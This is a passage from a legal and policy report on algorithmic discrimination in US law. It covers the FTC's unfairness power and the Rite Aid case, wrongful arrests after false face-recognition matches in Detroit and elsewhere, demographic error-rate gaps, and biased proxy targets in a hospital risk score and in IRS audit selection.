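*Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) argues that unfairness is a separate test from disparate impact, although regulators have often treated the two as similar. The unfairness test weighs total harm against total benefit instead of comparing groups, which could work against a small group. If the system in the example reduced theft enough to save each of the 20,000 shoppers one dollar, the benefit would be $20,000, or about $333 for each of the 60 innocent people stopped. A regulator who valued the harm of a false accusation at less than $333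 could call the system fair, even though five-sixths of the people it harmed were Black.

### The case for using the FTC, and the objections

Selbst and Barocas earlier predicted that employers could justify most hiring models. In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they argue that the FTC offers a way around such limits because Section 5 covers areas of life, companies, harms and business practices that discrimination statutes miss. The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024) summarises the practical advantages. The FTC can act against a software vendor as well as its customer, so Workday's argument that it is not an employer would not matter. The FTC does not need to assemble a class of victims and has to show only that injury is likely. It can also investigate, sue, hold its own hearings and write rules.

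They also answer the worry about small groups. They say the FTC has usually kept its weighing of costs and benefits simple, and in discrimination cases has asked whether the costs are "strictly necessary to achieve the benefits". Under that approach, a shop would have to justify the software's extra errors on Black faces, not just show that face recognition is useful overall.

Selbst and Barocas suggest that the FTC proceed as it has with data security, where its settlements gradually showed companies what it considers reasonable. The Rite Aid order did this to some extent. Mayer Brown advised other companies to review their use of biometric data, staff training and vendor contracts in light of it. Upturn (2022) wanted the FTC to go further and write a general rule, partly because civil rights laws do not require companies to look for discrimination in their algorithms. The FTC asked for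 comments on such a rule in 2022 but never adopted one.

This approach depends on the FTC's willingness to act, because customers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves or force the FTC to bring a case. The FTC took more than three years to sue Rite Aid after the press exposed the system, and by then the company was bankrupt.

It is also doubtful whether Section 5 covers discrimination at all. The FTC first claimed in 2022 that it does, in a case accusing Passport, a group of car dealers, of charging Black and Latino customers more. Commissioner Phillips dissented, arguing that the FTC Act is not an anti-discrimination statute and that its text does not address disparate impact. The CFPB also tried to use its own power over unfair practices against discrimination, but a federal court struck that down in 2023. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the bureau dropped its appeal in April 2025.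 Opponents could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance.

Those doubts apply less to Rite Aid than to Passport, because calling the police on innocent people is an injury regardless of their race, whereas Passport's customers were overcharged only in comparison with white customers.

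### The FTC's change of policy

President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld his power to do so in June 2026, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. That left two Republican members. On August 7, 2026, the Commission announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context. It also gave up all discrimination claims under its unfairness power, even for intentional discrimination, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. It will still pursue intentional discrimination by lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

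The FTC justified the change partly by arguing that the theory would have no limits, because "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently". This objection is weaker against Section 5 than against a rule that condemned every difference, because a difference between groups would not by itself meet the unfairness test.

The FTC could still bring the Rite Aid case under the new policy, because the claim about false matches did not depend on comparing groups. But the FTC would be much less likely to demand that a company check for errors by race. A shop could then satisfy the FTC by reducing its false matches overall, even if the five-to-one gap in the example remained. A later Commission could reverse the policy, since it states how the agency will use its powers and does not change the Act.

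State consumer laws are another possibility. Gillis and colleagues note that all 50 states have statutes similar to Section 5, and that these generally let consumers sue. Some exempt whole industries, and 21 states exempt insurance. Others require a loss that a wrongly accused shopper may not have suffered, such as California's main unfair competition law, which requires a loss of money or property. A shopper thrown out before paying usually hasn't lost either.

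### Few cases outside jobs, homes and credit

*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collected 15 American lawsuits, investigations and complaints about algorithmic discrimination. Ten concerned employment, housing or credit. Two concerned insurance but relied at least partly on the Fair Housing Act. Only three were clearly outside those sectors. The Rite Aid case relied on consumer protection law, Liapes's suit over life insurance ads relied on California's Unruh Act, and a challenge to New York's use of risk scores in parole decisions relied on the Constitution. None of the three used a federal statute that bans discrimination in a particular sector.

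The count is suggestive, but the sample is small and the researchers say it is incomplete. One of their searches used the names of particular agencies, including the housing and employment regulators, which would tend to turn up cases in those sectors. The figures also cannot measure how much discrimination occurs elsewhere, because if people harmed in shops have no usable legal claim, they will file few lawsuits however often the software fails.

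Most of the more recent suits over face recognition in shops and venues do not rely on discrimination law. In January 2024, Harvey Murphy sued Macy's and the owner of Sunglass Hut in Texas. He alleged that face recognition had wrongly identified him as the robber of a Houston shop, that he was in California at the time of the robbery, and that other inmates attacked him in jail after his arrest. His claims rest on ordinary injury law, such as negligence, so he does not have to show that the software treats any group worse.

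Madison Square Garden, a New York arena, used face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing its owner. Title II covers arenas, but being a lawyer is not a protected trait. People affected by the policy sued under a city law that bars businesses from selling or otherwise profiting from biometric data. A federal judge dismissed that claim in 2024 because the owner's use of the data did not count as profiting from it under the law.

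Illinois gives shoppers a stronger claim. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act generally requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face, and lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In August 2025, a customer used it to sue Home Depot over cameras at its self-service tills, which he said had scanned his face without consent. All 20,000 shoppers in the example could sue under the Act if the shop had not obtained their consent. The 50 innocent Black shoppers would have the same claim as everyone else, and the shop could end its liability by getting consent, without making the software more accurate.

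## Arrests in Detroit after false face matches

A false face match can lead police to jail someone, which is a more serious harm than being thrown out of a shop. Police forces are part of government, so unlike Rite Aid, they must also obey the Constitution. Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit, won money and new police rules after a false match led to his arrest. His main claims concerned the weak evidence for the arrest, so a white man could have brought them too.

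### From a shop video to an arrest

On October 2, 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The shop's cameras filmed him from above in poor light and never caught his face clearly. A salesperson spoke to him face to face for about 25 seconds. The *First Amended Complaint* (2023) from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, describes what the police did next.

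The police did nothing for five months, until an investigator sent a still from the video to the Michigan State Police for a face recognition search in March 2019. They sent back a report naming Williams, because the software had matched the still to his expired driving licence photograph. The state also held his current licence photograph, but the software had not returned it as a likely match. The report gave no confidence score and left out the other candidates. It carried a prominent warning that the result was only a lead and not probable cause, the reasonable grounds that the Fourth Amendment requires for an arrest.

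Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May. He tried to show photographs to people who had been in the shop, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. He turned instead to a security consultant who had seen the thief only on the same video. She picked Williams from photographs of six men while holding a still from the video. A detective had already told her that face recognition had produced a match, and Bussa stood a few feet away as she chose.

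Bussa requested a warrant that day. He wrote that face recognition had produced a "hit" and that the consultant had identified Williams. He did not mention that the picture was blurred or that she had never seen the thief in person. A magistrate issued the warrant in August.

In September, prosecutors dropped charges against Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police had also arrested after a false match. Six days later, the department adopted a policy that ruled out face recognition for non-violent thefts, but it did not review the searches it had already made. On January 9, 2020, officers arrested Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

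This account comes from Williams's side and was never tested at trial. But James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, publicly called Bussa's investigation "sloppy" and admitted that the picture was blurry.

### The settlement and its rules on matches

Williams sued in April 2021 and settled in June 2024. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The agreement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Its main rules are:

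- Police may not arrest someone on a match alone, or on a match followed by a line-up. They need additional, independent evidence.
- They may not hold a line-up just because of a match. Only an eyewitness may take part, and nobody may tell the witness about the match. The officer running the line-up must not know which photograph shows the suspect.
- They may search only with still images, and only when investigating a serious violent crime or a first-degree home invasion.
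- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. If the case leads to charges, prosecutors must receive a report on any defects in the picture.

The restrictions on line-ups address the risk that a witness will repeat a false match. Face recognition software picks out people who look like the suspect, so a witness who then sees an innocent person's photograph is likely to make the same mistake. Philip Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, called the result a "rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Both identifications rest on the same resemblance, so the witness does not independently confirm the match, despite seeming to.

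Detroit also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads since 2017, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. The city did not admit liability.

### Porcha Woodruff and the number of known cases

In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking. They had run video from a petrol station through face recognition and put an old photograph of her in a line-up, and the victim had picked her. Police held her for 11 hours, although surveillance footage showed that the woman they wanted was not pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

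Woodruff sued the officer who had sought the warrant. Judge Judith Levy ruled against Woodruff on August 5, 2025. The Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman* reports that Levy found the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but held that Woodruff had not shown a lack of probable cause. Levy also found that the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out, according to Michigan Public (2025). Woodruff's lawyer said he would appeal.

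The settlement's rules would have prohibited an arrest based only on a match and a line-up, but they were adopted after Woodruff's arrest and are stricter than the Fourth Amendment was in her case. Her case was harder than Williams's because the person who identified her was an actual eyewitness.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a wrongful-arrest suit over a face recognition match to proceed. Alain Vizcay Osorio had spent time in jail on suspicion of cheque fraud, although he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Judge Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages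 unless they broke clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case has not gone to trial.

Fifteen people in the United States are known to have been wrongfully arrested after a false face match, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026). In March, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine. It says most of the documented cases involve Black people, but one involves a white grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail over a fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

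The true number is almost certainly higher, because people who plead guilty or never learn that police used face recognition are unlikely to appear in these counts. The counts also don't give an error rate. New York's police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years of using it, but nobody has published how many of the people arrested were innocent.

### How error rates differ between groups

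*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made the unequal accuracy of face-analysis software widely known. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female, using photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study did not test whether software could tell one person from another, so it did not measure the risk of a false match.

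The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. When comparing two photographs, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and Black faces as for white faces. The gap depended on the algorithm, and some of those that search a whole database, the kind of search Michigan's police ran, showed little difference between groups.

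NIST still tests new algorithms. Its recent results, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, show large improvements in accuracy but also large gaps. In one test, an algorithm compared pairs of police photographs at a setting that allowed one false match in a million comparisons of different people. The best one in March 2026 missed only one true match in 500. The gaps in false matches are much wider than those in missed matches:

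| Comparison | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|
| West Africans to Eastern Europeans, average of the ten best algorithms | about 23 |
| Women to men, same algorithms | about 4.6 |
| People over 65 to people aged 20–35, same algorithms | about 2.9 |
| West African women over 65 to Eastern European men aged 35–50, best algorithm in March 2025 | 358 |

The last ratio, which compares roughly one false match in 50 with one in 15,000, is the least reliable because NIST has fewer photographs of such narrow groups. NIST uses country of origin as a substitute for race, and countries may differ in their cameras or in how often they attach the wrong name to a photograph. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice the ratio between racial groups is about 1.5. He has a commercial interest in a low figure, but he is right that NIST's ratios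 may not apply directly to Black and white Americans.

### A low average and a large ratio

A face-matching tool can be right nearly all the time and still fail one group far more often than another. For example, a tool might make 1 false match in every 100,000 comparisons of white men and 20 in every 100,000 comparisons of Black women. If half the comparisons involve each group, the average is 10.5 in 100,000. A seller could then accurately advertise the tool as right more than 99.98% of the time, even though its false match rate is 20 times as high for Black women as for white men.

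The difference between those rates is only 0.019 percentage points. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes the same pattern in NIST's tests, where ratios often exceed 100 but absolute differences are often below 1%. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, so either rate may be acceptable. But a police search, like a check against Rite Aid's watchlist, compares a face with many photographs, and each comparison adds to the chance of a false match. Searching 100,000 photographs would produce about 1 false match if they all showed white men and about 20 if they all showed Black women.

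Police searches are often riskier than this example because the software may return a list of the closest faces, however weak the resemblance. If it lists 25 different people, at least 24 are innocent, and all 25 are if the culprit is not in the database. Better software cannot fix this problem, and Detroit's new lead reports must disclose it.

Poor pictures make errors more likely. NIST's tests use fairly good photographs, such as those taken at a passport desk, while the still of the Shinola thief was dark and blurred, and a cap partly hid the face. Even a modest change can matter. The best algorithm for police photographs missed about 1 true match in 30 when it compared pictures from a kiosk with visa photographs. The Federation also cites some evidence that gaps between groups widen as the task gets harder. If so, NIST's ratios could understate the gaps in police work, but nobody has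 a large collection of surveillance pictures with known identities to test this.

Human reviewers do not reliably catch the software's mistakes. The software is already better than people on many tasks, and its errors tend to involve faces that people also find hard to tell apart. In Williams's case, several officers saw the blurred picture, and none stopped the investigation.

### The Constitution's requirement of intent

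Supreme Court precedent makes it hard to use the equal protection guarantee against a police force whose software fails more often on Black people. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the Washington, D.C., police challenged a verbal test that Black candidates failed about four times as often as white candidates. They relied on the Constitution because Title VII did not yet cover government employers when they sued. The Court held that an unequal effect does not violate the Constitution unless the government had a discriminatory purpose. It worried that a broader rule could put many tax, welfare and licensing laws in doubt because they burden poor people, and therefore Black people, more heavily.

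Under *Feeney*, knowing about an unequal effect does not prove a discriminatory purpose, so Williams could not have won just by showing that Detroit's police had read NIST's 2019 study.

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court limited the use of statistics to prove discrimination. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. In the study, people accused of killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those accused of killing Black victims, after adjusting for other factors. The Court assumed that the study was sound but ruled against McCleskey by 5 votes to 4, because he had not proved that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

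Williams would have faced the same objection. Error rates by race describe how an algorithm performs over many searches and are not evidence of Bussa's motives. McCleskey's statistics at least described decisions by people, who can have a purpose. The best evidence for an equal protection claim would be that officers demanded more proof before arresting white people the software matched.

Even if Title VI covers Detroit's police because they take federal money, Williams would still have had to prove intentional discrimination after *Sandoval*. The Justice Department has since repealed its Title VI rule against unintended discriminatory effects.

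### What Williams actually claimed

The final version of Williams's complaint contained four claims and did not use the equal protection guarantee or Title VI.

| Claim | Against | Does race matter? |
|---|---|---|
| False arrest, under the Fourth Amendment | Bussa | No |
| Causing the false arrest through poor policies and training, under the Fourth Amendment | The city and its police chief | No |
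| Denial of equal public services, under Michigan's Elliott-Larsen Civil Rights Act | The police chief and Bussa | Yes |
| False arrest, under Michigan's constitution and common law | Bussa | No |

Only the third claim was about discrimination, and it relied on a state law. Williams argued that the police had denied him equal enjoyment of a public service by using technology that misidentifies Black people more often. The parties settled before that argument went to trial.

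The settlement reflects the other three claims. In his complaint, Williams asked the court to stop Detroit from using face recognition while its error rates differed materially by race. The settlement contains no such ban and sets no limit on the difference in error rates. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, officers must learn that the technology misidentifies people of colour at higher rates. The rules on arrests and line-ups, however, apply in the same way to everyone.

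Claims about the arrest suited Williams because he could prove them from his own file, without the algorithm's error rates or a comparison with white suspects. Such claims would not help someone whom police questioned or put in a line-up after a false match but never arrested. A police department could also meet the Fourth Amendment's requirements by checking every match properly, even if its software still led detectives to innocent Black people more often than to innocent white people.

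These suits are also slow and uncertain. According to Kamani (2026), Oliver received $110,000 in *Oliver v. City of Detroit* in August 2024, almost five years after prosecutors dropped the charges. Woodruff has so far lost.

### Limits on police use, or better software

By 2023, at least 20 American jurisdictions had banned police use of face recognition, including San Francisco, Boston and Minneapolis, according to Williams's complaint. Part of the case for a ban is how police have treated less strict rules. The report naming Williams included a warning not to arrest him based on it. Osorio says the detective's department in Kentucky treated matches only as leads. Robert Dillon, the Florida man in the ACLU's June announcement, alleges in another *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that police let software "stand in for an investigation" and arrested him over a crime in Jacksonville Beach, where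 he had never been.

A ban also gives up the benefits of face recognition, which police have used to find missing children and identify trafficking victims, as the Federation notes. New York's 2,878 arrests suggest that the technology produces many leads, but they do not show how many of the crimes police would have solved without it. Detroit's approach keeps some of these benefits while restricting searches to serious crimes and requiring other evidence. Its rules are also stronger than a warning, because a court can enforce them and an officer who breaks them can lose his job. New Jersey legislators are considering a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants.

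NIST's results show that some companies have greatly reduced the accuracy gap between groups in successive versions of their software, while others have let it grow. Supporters of better software argue that the bias problem is already shrinking. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, cites a finding by US border officers that race had a "negligible" effect on the accuracy of their face matches, using travellers' citizenship as a proxy for race. That is good evidence for border checks, where people face a camera in decent light, but weak evidence for matches made from a blurred shop still.

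A model policy for police forces from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires an algorithm that NIST has evaluated and that meets a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but it leaves the percentage blank. The choice of accuracy measure matters more than the percentage, because many algorithms find 98% or 99% of true matches in every group. They would pass a 98% minimum for true matches even if they produced 100 times as many false matches for one group as for another. A useful standard would set a maximum false match rate for each group and test algorithms on pictures like those police use.

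Better software would reduce the number of innocent people whom police investigate and could make that burden more equal. Rules on evidence would protect people the software still misidentifies. These rules are more urgent, because no algorithm can find a culprit who is not in the database, and a city can adopt the rules without waiting for better technology.

The US Commission on Civil Rights, an independent federal body that investigates and advises but cannot enforce the law, recommended parts of both approaches in *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). It examined the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development, and found that no federal law expressly regulated the government's use of the technology. The Commission urged Congress to fund a NIST procedure for testing systems under the conditions in which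 agencies use them, and to give people harmed by the technology a way to seek a legal remedy. Congress appears to have done neither. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (May 2026) still listed accuracy across demographic groups among the issues for legislators to consider.

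## A health-care score and a tax-audit score with the same flaw

A score can harm people even when it predicts accurately, if its developer chose the wrong thing to predict. Researchers found this flaw in a score that American hospitals used to offer patients extra care, and in the system that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, used to choose which low-paid workers to audit. Neither system took race into account. The developer and the IRS both responded to the findings without a lawsuit, which matters because anti-discrimination law gives the patients and taxpayers little help.

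### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in 2019 by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one of the most widely used products. The paper did not name the developer, but press reports identified the company as Optum, part of the health insurance group UnitedHealth. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

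The software uses a patient's insurance claims from one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the cost of the patient's care the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

The researchers had the scores, medical records and bills of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so they could compare people to whom the software had given the same score. They tested whether the score was calibrated across race, which means that

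average outcome of Black patients with score R = average outcome of white patients with score R

for every score R. If the outcome is the next year's cost, the score came close to passing. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. If the outcome is illness, it failed. At the threshold for automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe anaemia.

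Both results can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, although everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including problems with transport, work and childcare that make appointments hard to keep, distrust of the health system, and bias among doctors. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

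The researchers estimated the effect on referrals by simulating a score without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No hospital could achieve quite that result, because the simulation used hindsight about how ill each patient turned out to be. The researchers therefore also trained models that a hospital could use. When they trained a model to predict total cost, 14.1% of the patients it ranked in the top 3% were Black. When they trained one on the same data to predict the number of active chronic illnesses, the share nearly doubled, to 26.7%. The second model would have been somewhat less useful to a hospital that mainly wanted to save money, because its top group accounted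 for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

Doctors had the final say on most enrolments but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients in each band whom the new model predicted to be sickest.

### What the developer did

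After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which repeated the test on its own data for 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The researchers then suggested keeping the data and the training method but changing the target to an index that combined predicted cost with predicted health. This change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

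The prototype was successful, and the two sides agreed to keep working together, without pay for the researchers. They hoped to include the improvement in a later version. It is unclear how many hospitals ever received a corrected score.

The publicity also prompted New York's insurance and health departments to write to UnitedHealth in October 2019. Citing state law, they told it to stop using the product unless it could show that the product had no racially disparate impact. No penalty appears to have followed.

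### Estimating the race of taxpayers

Hospitals record race, but the IRS does not, so nobody could compare its audit rates directly. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated race for about 148 million tax returns from 2014, of which the IRS had audited some 780,000. They used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood:

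odds of being Black = overall odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio is the frequency of that name or neighbourhood among Black people divided by its frequency among everyone else. About 12% of the population is Black, so the odds that a randomly chosen person is Black are 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or 0.136. If someone has a first name three times as common among Black people, a surname twice as common and an address five times as common, the odds become 0.136 × 3 × 2 × 5, or about 4.1, a probability of about 80%.

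The method assumes that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true because relatives often live near each other. The researchers therefore checked their estimates against the race that about 2.5 million taxpayers reported when they registered to vote in North Carolina, and the two matched fairly well.

They then calculated the gap in two ways. The first counts someone with an 80% probability of being Black as 80% of a Black taxpayer and 20% of a non-Black one, which blends the two groups and so understates the gap. This method gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. The second fits a straight line relating audits to the estimated probability. It overstates the gap, because names and neighbourhoods also reflect other factors that affect audits, such as income. Based on the two methods, the IRS audited Black taxpayers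 at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The researchers found similar gaps in four other years between 2010 and 2018.

### Two ways to choose whom to audit

Most of the gap comes from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. In 2014, it was worth up to $6,143 for a family with three or more children. The credit is "refundable", meaning that if it exceeds the tax owed, the government pays the difference. The IRS conducts nearly all of these audits by mail and usually holds back the refund until the audit ends. People who miss the deadline or cannot find the documents generally lose the credit.

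Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but in the researchers' main calculation that explains only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates. More than two-thirds comes from differences in audit rates among people who claim the credit. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants.

A system called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the claimants whom the IRS audited, without anyone reviewing its choices. The IRS designed it to find people who claim refundable credits they are not entitled to. But a claimant can also underpay by hiding income. To see how much the choice of target matters, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which show what the IRS would find if it audited anyone. They simulated different ways of choosing the same share of claimants, 1.45%:

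| Basis for choosing whom to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpayment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual choices | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

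The rows for "actual" amounts are benchmarks, since the IRS cannot know what an audit will find before it starts. The two "predicted" rows use the same data and the same kind of model, but changing the target from credits to all unpaid tax reverses the racial gap and raises the average amount found by about 70%.

The reason is that the two targets lead auditors to different taxpayer mistakes. Overclaimed credits usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. Random audits found this error on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. Elzayn and colleagues think family structure is part of the explanation, because an unmarried partner who helps raise a child often cannot legally claim that child. The largest underpayments come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black.

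The target explains only part of the gap between Black and other claimants. The gap was 1.96 percentage points, and it would still have been 1.08 points if the IRS had identified the largest overclaims perfectly. Errors in prediction probably account for part of the rest. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check who a child's parents are, and the father's name is missing more often for children whom Black taxpayers claim.

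The comparison with the hospital score is close but not exact. The hospital wanted to find illness and used cost as a convenient substitute, whereas the IRS deliberately looked for wrongly claimed credits. It had political reasons, including a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration promised stricter enforcement to protect the EITC from Republican cuts. Roughly a quarter of spending on the credit also goes to people who do not qualify for what they receive. A defender could therefore say that the system predicted the right quantity, although no law requires the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax.

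The existing target also kept audits cheap, because an audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. Switching targets would raise the share of these expensive audits from 3% to 93%. The extra tax found would exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would need more trained staff or have to audit fewer people.

### What the IRS changed

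In May 2023, four months after the researchers released their first version, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's own early findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face more audits than their share of the population would suggest. He said that the IRS did not and would not consider race when selecting returns. In September, the IRS (2023) announced three changes:

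- It would substantially reduce postal audits of the EITC and certain other refundable credits in the 2024 fiscal year.
- It had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, which tests suggested would make them more accurate and reduce the gap.
- It would try out two alternative ways of selecting EITC claims.

The first change reduces the number of people affected but does not correct how they are selected. If the IRS halved its audits of EITC claimants and chose them as before, the rates in the table would fall from 3.00% to 1.50% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for others. The IRS would still audit Black claimants at 2.9 times the rate of others.

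Two official reviews found that the IRS had not finished the rest of the work. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the IRS could better address equity when selecting refundable-credit claims for audit. GAO found no evidence that the IRS had ever comprehensively reviewed the rules and filters in the Dependent Database, according to FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), from the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), reported that EITC audits had fallen but that the IRS still had to define its process for reducing the racial gap. It also noted that the IRS had developed and tested two new selection models but did not yet have results.

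Since then, the IRS has lost many of the people it would need for more complex audits, which makes the cheap ones more tempting. Its examination and collection staff fell by about 36% between the 2024 fiscal year and January 2026, from 27,217 to 17,517, according to CFO Brew. The share of refundable-credit spending that the IRS classes as improper rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025, according to Cohn (2026) in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* predicts that the agency will go after these credits as "low-hanging fruit". Audits still fall mainly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers, according to Hood (2026) in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*. Nobody appears to have published a newer estimate of the racial gap, so it is unclear whether the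 2023 changes reduced it.

### Section 1557 and the hospital's patients

The two studies contain most of what a disparate-impact plaintiff has to prove. Each measures a gap, identifies the practice that causes it and describes an alternative that would serve the same purpose about as well or better. An employer would face a strong Title VII claim if there were similar evidence against its hiring test, but patients and taxpayers have no equally clear statute to rely on.

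Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act is the federal statute most useful to a patient. It covers health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital, because hospitals take Medicare and Medicaid payments. Unlike Title VI, it expressly counts federal contracts of insurance as funding. It would not normally bind a developer that only sells software to hospitals.

Section 1557 does not itself define discrimination. It refers to four older laws (Title VI for race, Title IX for sex, Section 504 for disability and the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 for age) and adopts their methods of enforcement. Courts have disagreed about whether all claims under Section 1557 must meet the same standard. In *Rumble v. Fairview Health Services* (2015), a Minnesota judge thought that Congress had probably meant to create a single standard for all health claims. In *Doe v. BlueCross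 BlueShield of Tennessee* (2019), a case about access to HIV medicines, the Sixth Circuit held that each claim must meet the standard of the older law for the trait in question.

The second view has been more common, and it is bad for a Black patient whose score was too low. Her claim would follow Title VI, so under *Sandoval* she would have to prove intentional discrimination. A hospital that bought a standard product had no such intention, since the whole industry judged these products by how well they predicted cost. Under the first view, she could argue for the more generous standard that applies to some disability or age claims, but that is a minority position.

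The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule in May 2024 that forbids covered organisations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes both software and paper flowcharts. Since May 1, 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use a protected trait as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. HHS said it would judge those efforts partly by the hospital's size and resources and by what the tool's developer had told the hospital about it.

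HHS does not appear to have repealed the part of the rule on decision tools as of December 2026. A federal judge in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025 but left this part in place.

But the duty is probably much weaker for race now. The 2024 rule takes its detailed list of forbidden racial practices from HHS's Title VI regulations. In July 2026, HHS removed unintended effects from what those regulations forbid, so the change seems to apply to Section 1557 as well. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) discusses how the change might affect racial health disparities. A hospital must still look for tools and reduce the risk of "discrimination". But if that word now covers only intentional discrimination by race, the hospital can argue that a score like Optum's creates no such risk. A patient who complains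 to HHS about unintended racial effects is unlikely to succeed, and she probably can't sue over them either.

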